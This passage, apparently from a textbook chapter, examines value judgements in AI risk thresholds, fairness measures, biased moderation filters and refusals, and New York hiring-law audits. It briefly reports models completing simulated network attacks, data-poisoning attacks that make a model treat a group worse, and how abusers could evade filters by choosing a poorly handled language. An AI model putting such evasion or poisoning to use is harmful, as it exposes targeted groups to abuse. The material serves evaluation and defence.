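Betz replies that scientists can avoid the decision. Rudner and Douglas seem to assume that policy makers need plain answers, such as "dioxins cause cancer" or "dioxins don't cause cancer". Scientists can instead hedge their answers by reporting the range of tumour counts, repeating the analysis with different models and significance levels, or stating what follows *if* one accepts a certain error rate. Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments,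 as an organisation that works this way. He favours this approach on democratic grounds, because if scientific advice contains the scientists' values, a handful of experts will be setting goals that elected institutions should set.

The engineers could follow this advice in one sentence by reporting that setting A is better if a miss is worse than 300 to 1,500 wrongful blocks, depending on how one labels the borderline requests. This is more honest than reporting a single curve.

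Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that treating this further uncertainty as unimportant is always a moral judgement. Elliott and Richards add that someone must decide which possibilities the range should include. Betz thinks that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and that doubting it even then is unreasonable scepticism. That seems right for many claims, but the "reasonable doubt" standard itself rests on a value judgement. Criminal courts use it because they think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A defender of the value-free ideal could accept this and say that all scientists should use one very high standard, so that none has to weigh consequences case by case.

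Hedging also makes advice less useful. Given only a range of 300 to 1,500, a company that thinks a miss is as bad as 800 wrongful blocks can't tell whether to choose A or B. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion partly by considering how scientists have to communicate their results, and argues that there are deep pragmatic reasons why advisers can't avoid value judgements. For example, if an official form offers only "low", "medium" and "high", the adviser has to decide where a probability of 4% belongs.

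### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies face this problem when they decide whether a new model is dangerous. Several companies that build the most advanced models have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards or take other precautions, so it has to decide whether the model has crossed it.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of these thresholds. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind's threshold is help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's lower threshold, called "High", is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Applying these thresholds requires deciding what counts as severe or meaningful, so saying that a model has crossed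 one is a mixed claim.

A company that wrongly concludes that its model has crossed the threshold will spend money on safeguards and refuse to help some honest biologists. If it wrongly concludes that the model hasn't crossed it, the company could help someone start an epidemic. Which error is more likely depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

OpenAI accepted this burden when it released GPT-5 in 2025. It said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold but, as a precaution, treated it as High. Under the blocking rule, this can be sensible even if the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. If a missed danger is 19 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, the company should add the safeguards once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%.

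Anthropic's decision about its model Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, is more complicated. Anthropic's framework at the time had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The framework called for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to judge whether the argument is compelling, and that raises Rudner's question of when evidence is strong enough.

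Anthropic explained its decision in the model's system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. According to the passages Anterola and colleagues quote, Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether any model crosses the lower threshold, so it kept the classification it had first adopted as a precaution for an earlier model in 2025. It concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross the higher threshold. But it conceded that, if the wording is taken "at face value", Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give "significant help" to people working on novel weapons. Anthropic said this reading was too literal and didn't match the risks the framework was meant to address, and it expected to revise the wording.

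So uncertainty about the lower threshold favoured caution, while the decision about the higher one depended on what "significant help" should mean. Anthropic's interpretation may well have been right, since a threshold that many existing models have already crossed can't single out the dangerous ones. But further testing of the model could not have settled the question, and the company that interpreted the wording also wanted to release the model. Publishing the reasoning at least lets outsiders dispute it.

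Thresholds also have no effect on dangers that the framework leaves out. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the stronger result triggered nothing in it, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

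### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Established risk management divides the work much as Jeffrey recommended. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the usual order. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, and the organisation compares their estimate with the criteria. Setting the criteria first makes it harder to call a risk acceptable just because the estimate is inconvenient.

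For advanced AI, the same company often does all of this. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", which left the companies to decide which risks were intolerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these commitments, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 all call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods open. The code of practice for the European law calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers don't agree on what they are. Engineers who assess nuclear plants can list most of the ways a plant might fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in too many ways for that, so two competent analysts could easily reach very different estimates of its risk.

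Jackson and colleagues also describe a tradition, drawn from treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, that treats some risks as categorically intolerable. In the blocking rule, this would set the cut-off at zero, which would forbid far too much, just as an infinite penalty for lying would. In practice, a red line has to forbid a particular act or capability, and someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough to show that a model has done the act or has the capability.

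### What harmonised thresholds take from data

Anterola and colleagues want all companies to share a minimum set of thresholds that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attacks of each kind per year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm that a successful attack does. They then add up the results and subtract the harm that would happen without AI. Some of the inputs are measurements, and others are not:

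| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly damage from cybercrime without AI | About $500 billion (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | An estimate from surveys of victims and spending on security |
| AI's success in the simulated attack | 6 of 10 attempts | Controlled tests |
| Each kind of attack's share of the damage | Chosen to add up to $500 billion | The researchers' assumption |
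| Effect of restricting access to the model | A multiplier for each type of access | The researchers' assumption |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Zero | The researchers' assumption |
| Level of harm for comparison | $1 billion | Laws in California and New York |

On these inputs, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of expected harm a year. This figure is proportional to the $500 billion damage estimate, but even if the true damage were $100 billion, the expected harm would be $13.6 billion, far above the reference level. The researchers are therefore fairly confident about public access, but much less so about restricted access, which would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion. Whether any real scheme does so depends on data nobody has yet collected, such as how often people get through identity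 checks.

The $1 billion figure is a value judgement taken from legislators, and it doesn't quite fit. The Californian law applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas about $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common attacks, most of which do little damage individually. A legislator who considers a single billion-dollar disaster intolerable might tolerate a 0.2% rise in ordinary cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. Their formula also has no term for what honest users lose when a company restricts a model, so it measures only one of the two errors, and whoever makes the decision has to judge the other.

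Their proposed threshold for cyberattacks doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A company would have to add safeguards once its model's success rate in the simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, because the step from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a cut-off such as 5%. They require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky success won't trigger the safeguards. But one success is always enough to put the lower end above zero, so the requirement doesn't prevent this.

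The balance between errors therefore depends on how many attempts the testers make. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of triggering the threshold in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The balance also depends on how much computing the model may use. The proposal sets this at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), although models do better with more. Under the proposal, someone has to justify the number of attempts rather than a 5% cut-off.

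For biological weapons, the researchers found the evidence too thin to propose a number. They would measure harm in deaths, partly to avoid a contestable conversion of lives into dollars, and would use the Californian law's figure of more than 50 deaths in one incident as the reference. Companies still have to decide whether to release their models, and without a probability they can't use the blocking rule. Jeffrey discussed an alternative for such cases, the minimax criterion, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He considered it far too pessimistic as a general policy, but he thought extreme caution was sometimes right and regretted that nobody could say exactly when. A company that restricts a model because it might help someone make a biological weapon is judging that extreme caution is right in that case.

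More testing would reduce the uncertainty, but somebody has to decide how much testing to require. European law obliges regulators to act proportionately, so they can't demand tests whose burden clearly outweighs their benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, describe this trade-off as another curve, with the burden of a test on one axis and the information it provides on the other. Researchers can rule out any test that is more burdensome than another and provides no more information. Choosing among the rest, they write, requires "a scientifically grounded normative judgment".

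One paper compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The cheapest shows the model which lines of code contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that succeeds may not be dangerous either. The most expensive test is realistic and covers many more flaws. A regulator could require the cheapest test first and the others only if the model does well, which would spare the makers of weak models most of the expense. For a strong model, the regulator would still have to decide how much remaining doubt justifies another round of tests.

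## Preventing bias and choosing a fairness measure

Adding up a filter's errors hides who suffers from them. Of the 5,000 harmless requests that setting A wrongly blocks, 4,000 might come from people who write in the same dialect, and the total cost would be no different. Bias prevention is the work of finding and reducing such differences between groups. It usually has four steps:

1. Choose the groups to compare, such as women and men or the speakers of different dialects.
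2. Choose a measure of fairness, such as how often the system wrongly blocks a harmless request from each group.
3. Test the system on each group and compare the results.
4. Correct the system by changing its training data, its training method or its threshold.

A bias test can only find differences between the groups it compares. A system may treat women and men equally well on average, and Black and white people equally well on average, but still treat Black women worse than everyone else. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* covers how to decide which groups to be concerned about and the moral reasons for objecting to differences between groups. The choice of measure is more disputed than the choice of groups because several popular measures conflict.

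### Why the measures conflict

The best-known dispute is about COMPAS, a program that scores how likely criminal defendants in the United States are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true, and that the gap ProPublica reported follows from equal reliability when one group reoffends more often.

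The proof uses four quantities, which we can calculate for each group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people flagged among those who don't reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of people missed among those who do reoffend.

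In a group of N people, N × p reoffend, and the program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR).

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the program has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both:

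| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, four in five people the program flags go on to reoffend, and the program misses one reoffender in five. Yet someone in group A who won't reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who won't. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, the base rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

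If base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, then, no program can have the same PPV, FPR and FNR in both groups. (There is one exception. A program that never flags anyone wrongly has a PPV of 100% and an FPR of zero in both groups, so it can also miss the same share of each.)

Engineers can still make any one of these measures equal across the groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common correction, giving each group its own threshold. Suppose that after engineers lower group B's threshold, the program wrongly flags 160 of the 800 people who won't reoffend and correctly flags 180 of the 200 who will. The FPR is now 20% in both groups, but group B's PPV has fallen from 80% to 53%. The correction has wrongly flagged another 120 people in group B and helped nobody in group A. Raising group A's threshold instead would spare some of its members a wrongful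 flag, but the program would miss more reoffenders. Both corrections treat two people with the same score differently because of their group.

### Whether any measure is better justified

Arithmetic rules out having every kind of equality at once, but the choice among them need not be arbitrary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives reasons for choosing different measures in different situations. If a positive result on a medical screening test only leads to a second look, missing a disease is the serious error, so equal false negative rates may matter most. If a flag puts someone in jail, a false positive means jailing a person who would not have offended, so due process favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one cut-off to every patient's score needs calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same probability in every group.

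These are moral arguments that depend partly on facts about what happens to people after a program flags them. Chouldechova, who calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", notes that some risk scores are used to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble, so a high score may be a benefit. A program with the same error rates could therefore be fair in one use and unfair in another.

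In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the statistical measures, including equal FPRs, are not necessary for fairness. He imagines that people receive coins labeled with their true chance of landing heads, and that an algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. This seems fair to everyone, but the algorithm's FPR can differ between groups. If everyone in one room has a 60% coin, the algorithm predicts heads for them all, so it is wrong about every coin that lands tails, and the FPR is 100%. If half the people in another room have 90% coins and half have 10% coins, the FPR there is only 10%.

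In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some critics accept that none of the measures they analysed is necessary for every automated decision. But they argue that Hedden's reasoning doesn't apply to most systems now in use, and that a measure may still be necessary for some of the most common ones.

One difference is that defendants don't come with labels that state their true chance of reoffending. Engineers estimate it from records, and the records may be unfair. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will catch more of its offenders, and its recorded base rate will rise even if its residents behave like everyone else. No calculation on those records alone can reveal this problem. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues more generally that if the "correct" answers come from discriminatory judgements under an earlier system,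 a better score on a fairness measure doesn't mean that justice has been done.

### Robustness training that protects some classes more

A defence can protect some groups better than others even if its designers never think about fairness. One example is adversarial training, which protects a classifier from images that an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice. Engineers generate such images and train the classifier to label them correctly.

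Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures with equal numbers of cats, cars and eight other classes. After adversarial training, a classifier recognised 93% of ordinary pictures of cars and 67% of attacked ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. In one comparison, adversarial training raised the classifier's error rate on ordinary pictures of cats from 11% to 35%, and on those of cars from 2% to 6%.

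Xu and colleagues explained this with a simple mathematical model of two classes, one of which varies more and is harder to recognise. Adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes towards the harder one, so the classifier loses accuracy on the class it already recognised less well. They then gave the classes with lower accuracy more weight and stronger attacks during training. The error rate on attacked pictures in the worst class fell from 83% to 70%, but the average error rate on ordinary pictures rose from 15.5% to 17%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the classifier is for and which mistakes matter most.

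*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) examined 17 robust models for the same pictures and found that cats were still the least protected class in 76% of them. More robust models also tended to have a larger gap between their best- and worst-protected classes.

But a larger gap isn't always worse. Before adversarial training, the attacks that Xu and colleagues used fooled the classifier on every picture, so all classes were equally unprotected. Afterwards, its accuracy on attacked pictures was 50 percentage points higher for cars than for cats, but it had improved for cats too. Shah and colleagues offer several fairness measures, including the size of the gap and, based on John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst off, the protection of the worst-off class. Adversarial training made the classifier less fair by the first measure but fairer by the second.

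Xu and colleagues suggest that a face-identification system might protect some ethnic groups less than others in the same way, but their experiments tested categories such as cats and cars, not groups of people.

### Filters that treat dialects and languages differently

Filters that read text provide more direct evidence about people. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 4,616 prompts for image generators and had a language model rewrite each one in five dialects of English, which gave 23,080 new prompts with roughly the same meanings. An open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English. The rate rose to 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but hardly changed in Indian English and fell to about 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts in some dialects, flagging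 30% in standard English and about 3 to 5 percentage points fewer in African American and Jamaican English.

The first filter might have been reacting to unfamiliar text in general. To check, the researchers added random spelling mistakes to the standard prompts. They used a model that compares meanings to make sure the misspelled prompts differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The mistakes barely changed how many harmless prompts the filter flagged, so it was reacting to something about the dialects.

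The researchers then retrained the filter. Training on standard English alone gave an average accuracy of 95%, but only 68% for the worst-served group. When just 1% of the examples were in dialect, the difference in false positives almost disappeared. It is encouraging that so little dialect data was needed, but the same language model produced the dialect prompts for both training and testing. Real speakers write in more varied ways, and none wrote or checked these prompts.

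Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, used test cases that native speakers had written or checked. They ran five filters on eleven languages, and measured how often each filter flagged harmless messages that resemble hate speech and how often it missed hateful messages that contain no slurs or swearing. Here are the results for two of the filters in three of the languages:

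| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both filters missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also wrongly flagged the fewest messages in Hindi, because they were poor at interpreting Hindi and so flagged little of it. Measuring only wrongful flags would therefore suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best. PolyGuard flagged harmless messages more often in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. A larger version of Qwen3Guard was much better than a smaller one at telling hateful from harmless messages in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi,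 so the improvement widened the gap between languages.

The researchers work for or advise a company that sells moderation software, and they disclose that they would benefit if others adopted their approach. The filters are meant to judge requests to a chatbot, but the researchers tested them outside that use. Both are reasons to doubt that the exact error rates would hold in ordinary use, but neither explains why the same filter did so much worse in some languages.

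### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Chatbots can also respond differently to the same request from different people. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a short biography, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", while others gave the instruction in a dialect. Qwen 3 never refused, but Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, refusals almost disappeared, though the answers were somewhat more negative about their subjects.

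Haq and Saldías think that words for racial groups trigger Gemma's safety training and that dialects do not. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker than their evidence that the responses differ. Of the 1,743 responses they counted as refusals, only 38 were outright, and the white biography produced more of those than any other condition. The rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt, which might reflect confusion as easily as caution. Whatever the cause, a user who mentioned being Black was less likely to get an answer.

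*VISTA* (2026) found even larger differences when models were asked questions about people in photographs. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of the Asian people and 35.4% of the Black people. Four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so large differences aren't inevitable. But the reason given in most of Qwen2-VL's refusals was that it is wrong to judge people by their appearance. Someone who agrees might want the other models to refuse more often, and would object only to Qwen2-VL applying the principle unevenly.

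### Bias as a security defect

These results suggest that uneven performance across groups is also a security weakness, which should matter even to engineers who think fairness is none of their business. Attackers look for weak points, such as a filter that misses 77% of hate in Hindi, and an abuser who speaks several languages can choose the one the filter handles worst. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, likewise found that models refuse to write harmful material about some groups but write it about others. Xu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that recognises most traffic signs reliably but is easy to fool about a few, which makes it unsafe at junctions with those signs despite its high average accuracy.

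Bias may also be a sign of tampering. An attacker who can alter training data could teach a model to treat one group worse, and *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) cites research on poisoning attacks designed to do this. An unexplained difference between groups is therefore a reason to inspect the data. Yu and colleagues want safety tests to cover distortions caused by the choice of data labelers. They found that the tests rarely incorporate research on unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

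The argument matters in practice where governments have removed bias from the remit of their AI security bodies, because it gives those bodies a reason to study some of it anyway. But it covers only part of what people mean by unfairness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the model Llama-3-8B refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." No attacker gains anything from that refusal. A security engineer could call it a failure of availability, but availability depends on how many legitimate users the system turns away. A filter that turned away twice as many people overall, but at the same rate in every group, would be fairer and less available.

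Checks for tampering have a similar limit. Suppose a bank's staff refused loans to Black applicants for thirty years. A security check would confirm that nobody had altered the bank's records, but a model trained on them could still repeat the discrimination.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) separate the two kinds of bias experimentally. They trained models on a standard dataset of 45,222 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their simplest model predicted a high income for men 19 percentage points more often than for women. When an attacker slightly altered figures such as age and weekly working hours, the gap grew to 24 points. Adversarial training prevented most of this increase, keeping the gap under attack to 19 points, but it left the original gap almost unchanged. To reduce the remaining gap, the researchers had to set an explicit limit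 on it and train the model to stay within that limit.

Part of that remaining gap reflected a real difference in the data, where a larger share of men than women had high incomes. Someone who wants to use the model to offer credit may still see a lot to fix, even if someone who wants it to describe incomes correctly may see nothing wrong, and security considerations don't help decide between these views.

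### Reporting every measure

Engineers who don't want to choose a fairness measure can report them all and leave the choice to whoever uses or regulates the system. This has the same attraction as publishing a filter's whole curve, since people who disagree could all check the figures.

Reporting only one fairness measure can be misleading, because it can miss a change in another. Rivas and Frank limited the gap between how often their models predicted high incomes for men and for women. Under attack, the limit reduced this gap from 19 points to 9 in their simplest model. But without the limit, that model correctly identified men with high incomes 16 points more often than women with high incomes, and with the limit, it identified the women 3 points more often. In a small neural network, a 10-point advantage for men on this second measure became a 10-point advantage for women. Each figure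 is an average of three runs that varied by about 5 points, so the reversal is clear only for the neural network.

Useful reports also need to include the uncertainty in their figures. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had an error rate of exactly 10% in each of ten languages and engineers tested it on 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would typically differ by about 9 percentage points by chance alone. Ranking the languages would then make the filter look worse in some of them, even though it worked equally well in all ten. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed fairness tests for hiring software and found that researchers had reported 75% of results without any estimate of how much they might vary. They propose a standard report card that shows decision makers the size of a possible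 harm and the uncertainty about it.

However, a complete report is impossible. Four measures for eleven languages make 44 figures, and adding gender and three age groups brings the total to 264. Engineers have to stop somewhere, and they can only report on groups they have thought of and have data about. Adding more measures also doesn't remove the conflict between them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria. It shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group from the data a model uses, both overall and among people with the same outcome, leaves nothing useful for prediction.

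The reader of the report then has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Under a common rule in American employment practice, a selection process is suspect if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Hiring audits call this comparison the impact ratio. Wilson and colleagues point out that the 80% threshold comes from legal tradition, and that no evidence shows it is a better measure of unfairness than 70% or 90%.

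Laws and standards settle some of these questions for particular uses. Otherwise, the company usually decides, because it has to choose one filter to launch even if it publishes all 264 figures. Rivas and Frank tried five limits on the gap between men and women. In their simplest model under attack, the strictest limit almost eliminated the gap but reduced accuracy, averaged over people with high and low incomes, to 59%. Guessing would score 50%. The loosest limit left a gap of 15 points and an accuracy of 71%. A regulator or a citizens' panel could choose among the five limits as competently as the engineers could, if consulted before the launch.

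## Auditing AI systems

An audit compares a system with a stated criterion and reports whether the system meets it. People usually trust the result more if the auditor is an outsider, and even a company that publishes 264 fairness figures is reporting on itself. Akula and Garibay (2021), in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms*, expect AI audits to become as normal as financial ones and describe them as "the formal guarantee that algorithms are legal, ethical, and safe", but most audits establish much less than that.

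An auditor needs records, access, a criterion, and enough independence to report a failure. For the chatbot filter, the first three might be a log of every request with its score and the filter's decision, permission to read the log and send test requests, and a rule such as "blocks at most 2% of harmless requests". Independence is hard to achieve because the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring audits in New York City, cites research on air pollution which found that outside auditors, as well as the polluters, reported false data.

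### Whether auditability is neutral

There is a good case that making a system auditable favours nobody's ethics. If a safety filter logs the requests it blocks and allows, a free-speech group could use the log to count the nurses who were turned away, and a suicide-prevention charity could use it to count the dangerous requests that were missed. The two groups may want opposite changes to the threshold for blocking, but both benefit from the log.

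However, a log only helps people check standards that depend on information it contains. If a hiring tool's records don't include applicants' race, nobody can use them to find out directly whether the tool rejects Black applicants more often. Somebody has to decide to collect that information, and some applicants would rather not give it.

Keeping records also creates risks. The filter's log contains the messages of people who asked about lethal doses, and a thief or a prosecutor might want to read them. Companies also have secrets to protect. Akula and Garibay think full access to a model is better suited to internal auditors or in-house consultants, because it involves sharing so much information. The auditors with the most access may therefore be the least independent. A log can be neutral between different standards for the filter, but deciding to keep one still requires weighing accountability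 against privacy and secrecy.

### Scope and criterion in New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance*. Employers who use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tools every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools. The law settles some choices about how to audit and leaves others to employers and auditors.

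An audit begins with deciding which systems it covers. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a score and an interview each count for half of the decision, the tool is not covered, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. How much weight an employer gives a score is a factual question, though outsiders can rarely check the answer. But the city made an ethical choice when it wrote rules that exempt a tool that decides half of the outcome.

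The criterion is mostly an ethical choice. Local Law 144 requires auditors to compare applicants by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not by age. In 2023, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case about software that automatically rejected all older applicants. Such software could still get good results in a Local Law 144 audit.

The criterion also doesn't cover whether the tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who tried an AI interview app, answered every question in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. A tool that chose applicants by lottery would do very well in the audit because it would select every group at about the same rate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing company, describe the law's tests as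 a minimum and list the groups the law covers among the matters that need attention. The city council chose this criterion itself, whereas European law leaves much of the choice of criteria to standards bodies.

### Access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules give little guidance on how an auditor gets access to a tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. These choices limit what an audit can find, though they sound like technical details.

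Akula and Garibay describe seven levels of access that auditors can have to an AI system. At the lowest, auditors cannot use the system and rely on checklists about how the developers built it. At the next level, they can send it made-up inputs. Higher levels add the real inputs, then the actual outcomes, then control over the model's settings and knowledge of what its training rewarded. At the highest level, auditors see everything the developers see.

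Auditors who have a hiring tool's inputs but no data on job performance can compare how often it selects men and women, but they can't find out how often it rejects people who would have been good at the job. Since several measures of fairness conflict, an agreement about which data auditors can access can determine which measure they use before anyone has discussed fairness. More access wouldn't entirely solve this problem in hiring, because nobody observes how well rejected applicants would have done.

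Most employers rent their hiring tools from other companies, so usually neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the training data. Technical work can establish what an auditor can calculate with each level of access, but how much a company should have to reveal is partly an ethical question, because the company's interest in secrecy and the privacy of the people in its data compete with the interests of rejected applicants.

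### Measuring the impact ratio

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is

20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67.

That is below the customary threshold of 0.8, or four-fifths. The tool could reach it by selecting 40 more women or 50 fewer men, though selecting fewer men would help none of the women.

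Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software to carry out the law's tests, which is good evidence that the calculation is technical. People would get 0.67 from these numbers whatever their view of discrimination. But choosing which ratio to calculate is not purely technical. The same tool rejects 70% of the men and 80% of the women, a ratio of 0.875, so an auditor who compared rejection rates and used the same cut-off would find nothing to investigate.

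The result of an audit also depends on the choice of data. Employers may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if they disclose this. The rules also allow an audit to omit a racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data. There is a sound statistical reason for this when the numbers are small. In an audit of 500 applicants, 2% is ten people, and one more interview would raise the group's selection rate by ten percentage points.

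But the rules also let employers pool their data with others who use the same software. In a pool of 200,000 applicants, a group of 3,900 falls below 2%, although it is large enough to estimate a selection rate of 20% to within about 1.3 percentage points. A minimum number of people would fit the statistical reason for leaving out small groups better than a minimum share. *Null Compliance* found that published audits had left out 20% of their impact ratios because the groups fell below 2%, and that most of these ratios were for indigenous groups.

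### Tolerance

The four-fifths mark comes from the US federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which Constangy's *The Big Ten* dates to 1978. It is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.67 suggests possible discrimination but doesn't prove it, and a ratio of 0.85 doesn't rule it out.

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.3, can comply. Other laws against employment discrimination still apply.

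The mark may also lose some of its official standing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. According to National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Withdrawing them would change the official view of whether an impact ratio of 0.67 is too low, but not the ratio an auditor reports.

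This is the clearest separation between measurement and values in the audit. But setting the tolerance isn't entirely an ethical choice, since it should allow for chance variation in small samples.

### What employers published

*Null Compliance* tested whether job applicants could find the information the law was meant to give them. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audits from 18 employers and notices about automated tools from 13. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published audits and 12 had posted notices.

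These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers who answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers who comply but can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students would have missed any notice sent only after someone applied.

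The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study, reports that people in the auditing business said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Another employer had published a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but took it down before the students began their search.

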